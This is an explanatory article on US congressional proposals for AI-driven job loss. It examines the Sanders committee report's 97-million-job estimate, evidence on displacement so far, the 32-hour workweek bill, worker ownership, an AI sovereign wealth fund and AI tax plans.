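# US politicians' proposals on AI and jobs: Bernie Sanders's programme and the alternatives in Congress

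## What did the Sanders report say, and how did it reach 100 million jobs?

Since 2025, members of the United States Congress have proposed rival plans for what the government should do if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a large share of paid work. One of the most ambitious comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. He is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority side) of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). On 6 October 2025, his committee staff published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which forecast that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

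The committee's minority staff wrote the report on Sanders's instruction. It is not a bill, and the full committee did not adopt its findings, although the committee's name is on the cover.

After the forecast, the staff listed many remedies, including a 32-hour workweek, worker ownership and a robot tax, which is a tax on companies that replace workers with machines or software. These remedies, and the alternatives from other members of Congress, have two aims. Worker protection, such as longer unemployment benefits, helps people keep work, find new work or get by between jobs. Redistribution moves part of AI's profits or ownership to workers or the public. Evidence that justifies one aim does not necessarily justify the other. How much protection workers need depends on displacement, the loss of jobs to machines or software. Redistribution could make sense even with very little displacement,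 if AI makes its owners much richer while wages lag. Some measures serve both aims, as a robot tax would if it paid for retraining.

All of the bills will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, but President Trump keeps the veto, as CBS News noted in *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy* (2026). Sanders is in line to chair HELP in the new Congress, but AI will compete with other priorities there. Robinson (2026), in *Vermont’s Sen. Bernie Sanders poised to get back powerful committee chair*, reported that Sanders wants the committee to push hard for "Medicare for All", a public health insurance plan covering everyone.

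### From 15,638 tasks to 97 million jobs

The staff started from O*NET, a federal database that describes what people in each occupation do. It lists 867 occupations and gives detailed tasks for 774 of them, a total of 15,638 tasks. The staff asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to classify every task by whether, within ten years, AI technology could not automate it, could automate it with a human in the loop, could partially automate it, or could fully automate it. "AI technology" included automated machines as well as chatbots, which is why fast-food counter and warehouse jobs rank near the top of the results.

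O*NET marks 11,905 of the tasks as core to their occupation and the other 3,733 as supplemental. The staff combined the ratings into one automation score per occupation, with each core task counting double. They turned that score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied the percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, as counted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and added up the results:

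jobs lost = sum over all occupations of (share displaced × employment in 2023)

The sum was 97 million. Fast food and counter workers contribute the most. The staff put their displaced share at 89% and their lost jobs at 3,310,372, which implies a workforce of about 3.72 million, since 0.89 × 3.72 million is 3.31 million. The same division works for any occupation in the staff's list of the twenty largest losses. Six of them look like this:

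| Occupation | Share displaced | Jobs lost | Implied workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3,310,372 | 3.72 million |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2,462,167 | 2.97 million |
| Registered nurses | 40% | 1,309,563 | 3.27 million |
| Software developers | 54% | 920,265 | 1.70 million |
| Home health aides | 40% | 1,574,601 | 3.94 million |
| Personal care aides | 25% | 973,098 | 3.89 million |

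The last two rows probably contain an error. BLS publishes a single employment figure for home health aides and personal care aides together, and each row implies a workforce of about 3.9 million. The staff seem to have applied two percentages to the same workers and counted them twice. If so, the total is too high by 1 to 1.6 million jobs. That is small beside 97 million, but O*NET divides occupations more finely than the employment data do, so other occupations may also have been double-counted. The twenty listed occupations add up to only 32.3 million jobs, and the staff did not publish the full list of occupations that make up the other two thirds.

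A more serious gap is that the staff wrote of "converting this score to a percentage of employees displaced" without giving the conversion rule or the numerical values of the four ratings. The whole estimate depends on this step. For example, GPT-4.1 might rate every task in an occupation as partially automatable. If the four ratings are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with "partially automatable" at 2/3, and the score is read directly as a share of jobs, two thirds of the workers are displaced, even though every task would still need a person for some of it. If only fully automatable tasks count, nobody in the occupation loses a job. Both rules are easy to defend, and a reader cannot tell which of them, if either, was used to reach the 97 million.

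### A model's opinion as data

Even if the conversion were sound, the estimate would still rest on 15,638 predictions by one language model about the next ten years. The staff did not report comparing them with ratings by human experts, or repeating the exercise with another model or different wording. Their method built on work by OpenAI researchers on exposure, meaning which tasks language models could affect. Many of the other forecasts that the staff quoted in support also concern exposure. McKinsey's "60 to 70%", for instance, is the share of employees' working time that technology could potentially automate.

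AI has advanced a good deal since GPT-4.1, and that model's ratings of what machines will be able to do may be too low as easily as too high. The main problem is that workers don't necessarily lose their jobs when a machine can do their tasks. The machine also has to be cheaper than the worker, which is harder to achieve at a fast-food counter, where wages are low. If automation makes a product cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the employer may then need as many people as before for the remaining tasks. New kinds of work may also appear. On this last point, the staff argued that "artificial labor" could take the new jobs as well, so that a laid-off factory worker could no longer retrain as a programmer. They cited research which found that from 1987 to 2016 automation removed work faster than new jobs replaced it. But their calculation makes no allowance for job creation, costs or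 demand, so the 97 million is a gross figure.

The staff were fairly frank about how little readers could rely on the estimate. "The reality is no one knows exactly what will happen", they wrote, and they described the result as "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The press release and news coverage were less cautious. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote in its press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, that AI could replace "up to 97 million jobs", as if the staff had calculated an upper limit. The news site The Hill wrote in *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* that more than 3 million fast food and counter workers "will be replaced".

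Three days after the report came out, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a critique titled *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (2025). He first argued that Sanders's staff had overlooked several studies in which AI tools helped the weakest performers most, in customer support, legal work and software development. Those studies bear on pay gaps among people who keep their jobs, but they don't affect the report's figure of 100 million jobs.

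Rinehart then compared the forecast with normal turnover. About 4 to 6 million American jobs end each month, or 480 to 720 million over a decade, so 100 million would be roughly a fifth of that or less. This is a poor comparison, because ordinary turnover includes everyone who quits for a better offer, and employers refill many of the jobs people leave. The staff were forecasting jobs that no person would fill again. Using Rinehart's own figure of 170 million workers, 97 million such jobs would be 57% of all employment.

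Rinehart's criticism of the method was stronger. Estimates of this kind are known to vary widely with the method used, and Rinehart recalled that a small change in approach had once cut the predicted job loss from 47% to 9%. The staff's model also took little account of what new technology costs a firm or how firms reassign tasks among their remaining workers. Because the conversion rule is unpublished, nobody outside the committee can check how much a similar change would alter the 97 million figure.

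### Have real wages fallen since 1973?

The staff wrote at the start of the report that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wages (wages after inflation) have fallen by nearly $30 a week. The job forecast does not use these figures, but much of the argument for redistribution depends on them, because they suggest that workers will not share in the gains from AI unless the law makes companies share them.

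The wage claim depends heavily on the choice of price index, and the report's footnotes don't name one. They cite a BLS series on the weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory employees, a group that excludes managers. These employees earned a little over $1,000 a week in 2025, so a fall of $30 is about 3%. The consumer price index (CPI) tracks what households spend directly. The personal consumption expenditures index (PCE) covers more kinds of spending, including health care that employers and governments pay for, and adjusts faster when people switch to cheaper goods. It has usually shown lower inflation. If the gap between the two averages a third of a percentage point a year, it compounds to about 19% over 52 years, which would turn a 3% fall in real wages into a rise of about 15%. Economists who prefer the CPI argue that it is closer to what workers pay when they shop.

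Weekly pay is also an imperfect measure because it drops when people work shorter weeks, as they now do, and excludes health insurance and other benefits. Still, a 15% gain in half a century is far less than the 150% growth in productivity. Ordinary pay has lagged far behind productivity on either index, but the claim that it fell depends on which index the staff used.

### How many jobs has AI displaced so far?

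BLS publishes no count of jobs lost to AI, but its general figures for November 2026 were weak. Payrolls shrank by 6,000, and unemployment fell to 4.0% only because people left the labor force, which lost about 178,000 that month and a million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Job growth in 2026 averaged 71,000 a month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). In that article, the economist Dean Baker explained that with almost no net immigration, even slower growth can keep unemployment from rising. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of 10 to 20% unemployment within one to five years, a forecast that the HELP staff quoted twice. Eighteen months into that period, the unemployment rate shows no sign of such a rise.

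Employers' own announcements are a more direct measure. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, collects planned job cuts and the reasons companies give. According to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, the most for that month since 2022, but the total for the year through November was 692,510, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Companies blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, 142,393 of those in 2026 and 214,218 since the firm began tracking the reason in 2023. These AI totals come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's data.

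The 2026 figure is about 13,000 a month. Reaching 97 million in ten years would take an average of about 808,000 a month. Displacement could speed up, and AI-related cuts in 2026 were already running 160% above the year before. The count could also be too high or too low. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, while others may replace people without announcing it.

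Surveying workers produces a much higher estimate. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of 170 million workers would be about 5 million people. But that estimate rests on fewer than forty respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go, and a handful of mistaken answers would change it a lot. Based on the two sources together, it is safe to estimate that AI has displaced hundreds of thousands of workers, and a few million is possible.

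Payroll records avoid the problem of stated reasons. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Their main exposure scores come from the same OpenAI research that the HELP staff built on, so the study is close to a first test of whether such scores predict lost jobs. The scores barely predicted lost jobs across the workforce as a whole. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the full sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The economists found no evidence of widespread displacement.

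Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and less because of layoffs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright rather than to help them with it. It remains when the economists leave out technology firms, and when they allow for higher interest rates.

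They do not claim that AI caused all of the divergence. Some of it predates ChatGPT. The gap narrows once they control for education, and it is wider in the ADP sample, which leans toward large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used one such survey, the government's monthly household survey, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had not been searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change that result. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a graduate who fails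 to get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the exposed occupation without being unemployed.

People who lose a job to AI seem to have a hard time afterwards. In research by the bank Goldman Sachs, they took about five weeks longer to find a new job, and those aged 35 and over fared worst (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The slowdown in hiring, by contrast, is affecting the young.

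Studies disagree on whether AI is also holding down pay. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo. They found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations where people used AI most, with the largest effect on the lowest earners, but detected no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted but base pay had not.

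## How would Sanders give workers more time, ownership and control?

When AI lets a company produce the same output with less labor, it can lay people off or keep everyone and shorten the week. Sanders wants the law to push employers toward the shorter week. In September 2026, he and Mark Takano, a Democratic representative from California, reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which would cut the standard workweek from 40 hours to 32 with no loss of weekly pay. His other main plans would give workers stock and board seats at large companies, and give the public half ownership of the biggest AI firms.

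### 32 hours for 40 hours' pay

The bill would make a 40-hour week more expensive for employers, though still legal, by changing the overtime rules in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Employers now owe covered workers time and a half after 40 hours a week. According to *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* (Sataua, 2026), that threshold would start to fall at least six months after the bill became law and would reach 32 hours after about four years. The 2024 version, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, would have lowered it each year, to 38, 36, 34 and then 32 hours. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, and they could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

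The bill covers "nonexempt" employees, those whom the 1938 act entitles to overtime, according to *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2026). They include most cashiers and customer service representatives. Many salaried professionals are exempt, so the bill would do little for many of the programmers and accountants whose tasks AI can already do. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff separately proposed extending overtime to everyone, including teachers, truckers and salaried employees.

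Suppose a covered worker earns $800 for 40 hours, or $20 an hour. If the worker earns the same $800 for 32 hours, the hourly wage rises 25% to $25. To keep the employer's wage cost per unit unchanged, the worker has to produce 25% more an hour, making in 32 hours what used to take 40. At 2% productivity growth a year, a 25% gain takes about eleven years. Achieving it within four years takes almost 6% a year.

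Sanders answers that the productivity gain has already happened. American workers are more than 400% more productive than in the 1940s, his office wrote in *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*. That is a fair argument about who deserves what, but wages, profits and prices already reflect those past gains, and an employer deciding whom to hire next year will compare $25 an hour with $20. Some large companies could pay the difference out of profits. Others would raise prices, hire fewer people or buy machines.

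Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College who has led research on four-day-week trials, makes the best case for acting anyway. In her Senate testimony, Schor (2025) argued that raising productivity with AI without shortening the workweek will "turbocharge layoffs and unemployment". Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week, at $800 each, and AI reduces the work it needs from 4,000 hours a week to 3,200. The firm can keep 80 people at 40 hours for $64,000 a week, or all 100 at 32 hours with no loss of pay for $80,000. Without a law shortening the workweek, it can save $16,000 a week by laying off 20 people.

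Whether the bill would remove that temptation depends on how it treats people who stay on 40 hours. If their base rate has to rise to $25, each costs $1,100 a week with overtime, so 80 people cost $88,000 and keeping all 100 is cheaper. If their base rate stays at $20, each costs only $880, so 80 people cost $70,400 and the layoffs still save money. The 2024 text forbids employers to reduce weekly pay or the regular rate, but it does not clearly require them to raise the rate of someone whose hours don't change. If it doesn't require that, the bill would reduce the savings from layoffs but not eliminate them.

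Schor's own forecast is also more modest than the bill, which allows less than five years for the move to a 32-hour week. According to Sataua, Schor estimated in 2026 that AI could let 35 million American workers, 28% of the workforce, make that move within a decade.

### What happened when hours fell

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the largest trial of a four-day week in July 2025. The trial followed 2,896 workers at 141 companies in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Each company spent about eight weeks cutting wasted time, such as unnecessary meetings, and then ran the shorter week at full pay for six months. Workers answered the same questions before and after, and reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental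 and physical health. The gains remained twelve months after the start, and more than 90% of the companies kept the four-day week.

Workers at twelve American companies that did not shorten their week showed no such change, as Galvin (2025) reported in *Four-day work weeks are good for employees’ mental and overall health*. But all the companies in the trial had volunteered, and presumably those that expected a shorter week to work were the most likely to sign up. The workers rated their own well-being, and those who wanted to keep their day off had a reason to give good answers. Average hours fell only from 39 to just over 34, according to The Fiji Times' *‘How we think about the future’*, so a company would need to raise hourly output by about 14% to make up for the lost time, not 25%. The researchers did not measure company-wide productivity, and a trial of this kind can't show what happens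 to hiring across an economy.

France tried something closer to what Sanders proposes. Its government cut the full-time week from 39 hours to 35 at constant pay, which raised the hourly wage by 11.4%, and reduced payroll taxes on low-paid jobs to offset some of the cost. *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) compared firms of 22 to 48 employees, which had to comply in 2000, with firms of 10 to 18, which had until 2002. It found that the reform as a whole did not change the number of jobs. The shorter week on its own reduced employment by 4%, with lower-skilled workers bearing the loss, but the tax cuts made up for it. Each job saved cost the government 63% of a year's wage. Firms also became more efficient, so output fell far less than hours.

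Sanders's bill would raise hourly costs more than twice as much as the French law. The bill's 2024 text offers employers no subsidy, and neither sponsor announced one in 2026.

Portugal cut its working week from 44 hours to 40 after 1996, without a subsidy, and banned employers from lowering monthly pay. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) found that hourly wages at the affected firms rose by about 6%, employment fell by about 2% and sales fell by 4%, while sales per hour worked rose by 4.4%. If job losses grew in proportion to hourly wages, a 25% rise in hourly cost would mean about 8% fewer jobs at these firms. That is a crude extrapolation from a much smaller change, and fast productivity growth from AI could reduce the loss.

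The Portuguese firms shrank by hiring fewer people rather than firing more, partly because Portuguese law makes firing difficult. American firms can fire more easily, but if they also responded by hiring less, it would hurt young people looking for a first job, the one group whose employment has already dropped in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Asai and colleagues also studied firms that had shortened their week earlier, through agreements with unions. Those firms did not lose jobs or sales. This helps to explain why the six-country trial had much better results than the laws, because firms that can shorten the week cheaply tend to do it first, leaving the law to affect mainly the other firms.

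Not every study finds job losses. Raposo and Van Ours (2010) found that job growth was later faster in the Portuguese regions and sectors most affected by the same reform. But *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, which covers five European reforms between 1995 and 2007, found that hours fell in the affected sectors and employment did not rise. There is little evidence that a shorter week spreads the same work over more people, but a good deal of evidence that it gives people more free time and better health.

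Making each hour of work more expensive would probably speed up automation to some extent. In Portugal, job losses and productivity gains were both larger in capital-intensive sectors, which suggests that firms there replaced some labor with machines, although the direct evidence of extra investment was too weak to be sure. Research by University of Zurich economists shows that higher minimum wages for low-skill jobs lead firms to develop more automation technology, while higher wages for skilled workers can hold it back. Sanders's bill would raise the hourly cost of employing cashiers but leave the cost of employing many engineers unchanged, which is the combination most likely to encourage automation.

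### Stock and board seats for employees

A shorter week would give workers a share of AI's gains as free time. The HELP staff also wanted workers to own part of their employers. Large corporations would have to distribute at least 20% of their stock to workers and let them elect at least 45% of the board of directors. A federal Employee Ownership Bank would provide more than $10 billion in cheap loans, loan guarantees and other help to workers who want to buy the business they work for. They could buy it through a cooperative or an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that holds shares on the employees' behalf.

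The Senate HELP Committee staff compared the board seats to those in Germany, where workers choose a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 employees and half at those with more than 2,000, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. Economists have long worried that owners will invest less if workers can claim part of the return. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) by comparing German stock corporations founded just before and just after a rule change in August 1994. That month, Germany stopped requiring worker directors at new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the requirement for existing ones.

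Companies with worker directors invested more and outsourced less, but did not pay higher wages. They also had more capital per worker, so the directors evidently did not use their seats to keep machines out. The study covers companies where workers held a third of the board seats, in a country with strong unions, and a 45% share in the United States might work differently. It is still evidence against the fear that worker directors drive away investment and the hope that they would raise pay or slow automation.

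The stock plan would move much more money, but unevenly. Newsday (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, and 20 percent of that is $193 billion. If the company had 5,000 employees, each would hold nearly $39 million in stock, while a cashier whose small employer bought the company's software would get nothing. Company stock benefits people who still work at a successful firm, not those who have lost their jobs to AI.

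Most of this program predates the current concern about AI. Takano first introduced the 32-hour bill in 2021. Sanders introduced a Senate version in March 2024, when the Senate HELP Committee's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Enact a 32-Hour Workweek* already cited AI as a reason. The 20% and 45% figures come from Sanders's 2019 presidential campaign, which also called for a ban on stock buybacks, in which companies buy their own shares. The staff's remaining proposals (stronger unions, paid family and medical leave, guaranteed pensions and the buyback ban) are also long-standing Sanders policies, and none of them depends on the forecast of 97 million lost jobs.

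### Half of the AI industry

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026 as a direct response to AI, and it would reach people whatever their job. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. This one would get its assets from a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock instead of cash.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI, including data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics and models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. The two parts could not own each other's stock or share directors, and the AI company could not lend to the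 other business. A company that failed to hand over the stock would still owe it, plus a $1 million penalty.

A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion and promised an initial dividend of more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

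The multiplication is right, since five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 each for about 340 million people. But this is a yearly payment, worth about $86 a month, whereas Andrew Yang's basic income plan in the 2020 presidential campaign offered adults $1,000 a month. Sanders has also suggested using the fund for health care, education and housing, and any money spent on those would not be available for payments.

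The source of the $350 billion is less clear. The fund could not sell its stock, and Sanders said that the money would come from company dividends, Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If the public's half is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion. To pay the fund 5%, they would have to pay all shareholders 5%, or $700 billion a year. Large American companies typically pay out between 1 and 2% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. The commission could press companies for bigger dividends, but they would then have less to invest.

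The bill could discourage investment in other ways too. A surprise tax on existing stock can't undo past investments, but this tax would also fall on every company that later passed $200 million in AI sales. The owners of a start-up worth $10 billion would lose $5 billion by crossing that line, so they would have good reason to stay below it, and investors would pay less for a share. The forced separation could also cut off AI divisions from the advertising or retail profits that now pay for their data centers. The bill contains rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax. Lower investment is also less of an objection for Sanders because he does not want AI to grow as fast as possible. He said the public "must have the ability to slow it down", though the dividend he promises grows only if the companies do.

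Opponents would challenge the tax in court. They could argue that it takes private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, or that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Supporters could call it an excise tax on doing AI business and point out that the Supreme Court upheld a corporate tax on similar grounds in 1911. No court has ruled on a federal tax that takes half of a company's stock. Sanders defends the tax mainly on moral grounds, arguing that AI companies built their products on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so they owe the public a share.

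Sanders cites the existing funds in Norway and Alaska as precedents. According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those funds hold revenue from natural resources that the governments already owned or controlled. The comparison works only for someone who accepts Sanders's argument that human knowledge is a public resource like oil.

DeHaven's other objection is that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while it owns them, because it would be investigating and suing firms whose share price paid for its programs. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, added that the government would have a reason to keep them from failing. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could still rescue the companies with other money, and voters used to a yearly check might well ask it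 to. Sanders also told the Associated Press, in the article Newsday carried, "We’re not going to lose any money, even if there is a bust". Taxpayers would not have paid cash for the stock, but in a bust they would still lose the income from it.

Sanders's main reply is that the public needs control as well as money. Commissioners could try to stop decisions that would destroy large numbers of jobs, and unlike today's owners, they would answer to the public. But shareholders normally vote on directors and mergers, not on individual layoffs or products, so the commission would have to act mostly through the directors it helped to elect. Its independence is also uncertain. Sanders's staff complained in the 2025 report that Trump had fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, another body that Congress had designed to be independent. In 2026 Sanders also introduced bills to halt the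 construction of data centers and, with Representative Greg Casar, to ban artificial superintelligence, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The Trump administration has shown interest in public ownership, though not in this bill. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, without mentioning AI, and the government has since taken stakes in steel, rare earth and chip companies. In June 2026 Trump said he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner", but he didn't say how large the stakes would be or propose legislation. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, but when Sanders met its chief executive, Sam Altman, they still disagreed widely about how much the public should own. Sanders suspects that Altman and Trump want to "buy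 off the public" with something like 5% of profits, and a stake of that kind would give the public no power to block company decisions.

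## How would members of Congress tax AI to pay for workers?

Sanders's wealth fund would take half of each large AI company's stock in a one-time transfer. Other members of Congress want to raise cash every year by taxing AI companies' sales, usage or profits. Such a tax can fund help for people who lose their jobs or discourage companies from replacing workers, but few of the proposals would do much of both.

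### What would a robot tax fall on?

Sanders's robot tax is the vaguest of the proposals. The summary of the 2025 report specifies only that large corporations would pay it and that workers harmed by AI would benefit. Near the end, the Senate HELP Committee staff describe it as a "direct excise tax on these technologies". An excise tax falls on a particular good, service or activity rather than on income or profit, so Sanders would tax the machines and software themselves. The report does not propose a levy for each worker replaced, which is what many people understand by a robot tax. It also does not set a rate or define the technologies.

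The choice of tax base matters because companies could avoid each tax in a different way. If Congress charged employers for every job they cut because of automation, employers could blame the cuts on weak sales, or stop hiring and let their workforces shrink. A new company that never employed anyone would also owe nothing.

A tax on machines needs a definition of a robot. Rinehart gives the example of programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run factory equipment. Low-skilled workers often use them on semi-automated lines, where people still operate the machines and check quality. Taxing the controllers could push factories back to cruder equipment without saving those jobs. Software is even harder to define. Rinehart warns that a failed California bill on automated decisions was broad enough to cover Excel spreadsheets.

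The staff separately proposed that Congress reduce the write-offs for equipment. Companies can now deduct the full cost of many machines in the year they buy them. On a $1 million machine, at the 21% corporate tax rate, that saves $210,000 immediately. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the same savings would be worth about $191,000 today at 5% interest. The fast write-off is worth about $19,000 more, or 2% of the machine's price. The change would not directly affect a company that rents AI by the month, because the company deducts the fee as an ordinary expense.

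The staff estimated that ending fast write-offs would raise around $1.5 trillion over ten years, but very little of that would come from AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed denying the most generous write-off to companies that control AI data centers. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. The two estimates differ in date and scope, but the second is 2% of the first, so most of the $1.5 trillion would have to come from other equipment, such as trucks and machine tools.

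### The tax gap between workers and machines

The economic case for these taxes begins with payroll tax. An employer who pays someone $60,000 a year also owes 7.65% for Social Security and Medicare, or $4,590. If the employer spends the $60,000 on AI services instead, it owes no payroll tax. Bill Gates has called for a tax on robots and on tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, to correct this imbalance. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, adds that companies can deduct their spending on AI, but they can deduct wages too. The employer's tax advantage from renting AI is therefore the payroll tax it avoids. Employers that buy machines also benefit from writing off the purchase quickly.

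*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which Sanders's staff cited without its figures, puts the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 to 33.5%, including the taxes that workers themselves pay. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In the paper's model, the best policy for the 2010s would have cut the labor rate to about 18% and raised the capital rate to about 27%. That would have raised employment by 4%, or more than 6 million jobs at today's level, and labor's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would have raised employment by 1 to 2%. The model predates generative AI, and most of its gains require lower taxes on work, which Sanders's staff did not propose.

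In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning examined how high a robot tax should be if its purpose is to reduce inequality. Robots lower some people's wages more than others', and an income tax can't fully offset that without discouraging work, so slowing their adoption a little can be worthwhile. Using evidence on industrial robots and American wages, they estimated the best rate at 1 to 3.7% of a robot's value, which supports a small tax on automation but not one high enough to stop it. They also showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

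AI could also reduce government revenue, since about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to research by Korinek and Lockwood cited in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). At the tax rates Acemoglu and colleagues estimated, every $100 billion of income that moved from wages to equipment and software would reduce federal revenue by roughly $20 to 28 billion. In *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood suggest relying more on consumption taxes if AI displaces much of human labor, because people will still spend money even if they earn less from work. Taxes on AI systems become important later, when those systems absorb a growing share of the economy's resources and human consumption is too small a tax base. This supports preparing to tax AI more strongly than it supports taxing AI while nearly everyone still works.

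### Casar's token tax

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has the most detailed plan for taxing AI use. He introduced the bill on 6 August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Large AI companies would work out two amounts each year and pay the larger:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process
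- 3% of their revenue from AI services, plus certain deals with affiliated companies

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the tax would start at 3% of a company's AI revenue or 2% of the value of its tokens, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth the same amount would owe $300 million. The token rate would apply only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be at a company that gives away a lot of free use. Casar said in an interview carried by TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* that taxing the higher amount stops companies from shrinking their bill by redefining a token.

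Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no seller to tax in the same way. The company using the model would pay instead, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This is the only part of the tax that depends on how AI affects workers. It would be hard to enforce, since a company could claim it used the model to speed up service and let its staff shrink later.

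Both rates rise once unemployment passes 5%. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the measure is U-4, which counts the officially unemployed plus people who have stopped looking because they think no job is available. With official unemployment at 4.0% in November, the lowest rates would very likely apply today. The trigger makes the tax work partly like insurance, but the rates would also rise in an ordinary recession, when AI companies would owe more for job losses they had not caused. The trigger would also miss young graduates who settle for work outside their field, because they do not count as unemployed.

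All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. States, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, elder care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week), with good health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. But they would only have to pay the applicable minimum wage, so a displaced accountant might have to change occupations and take a large pay cut.

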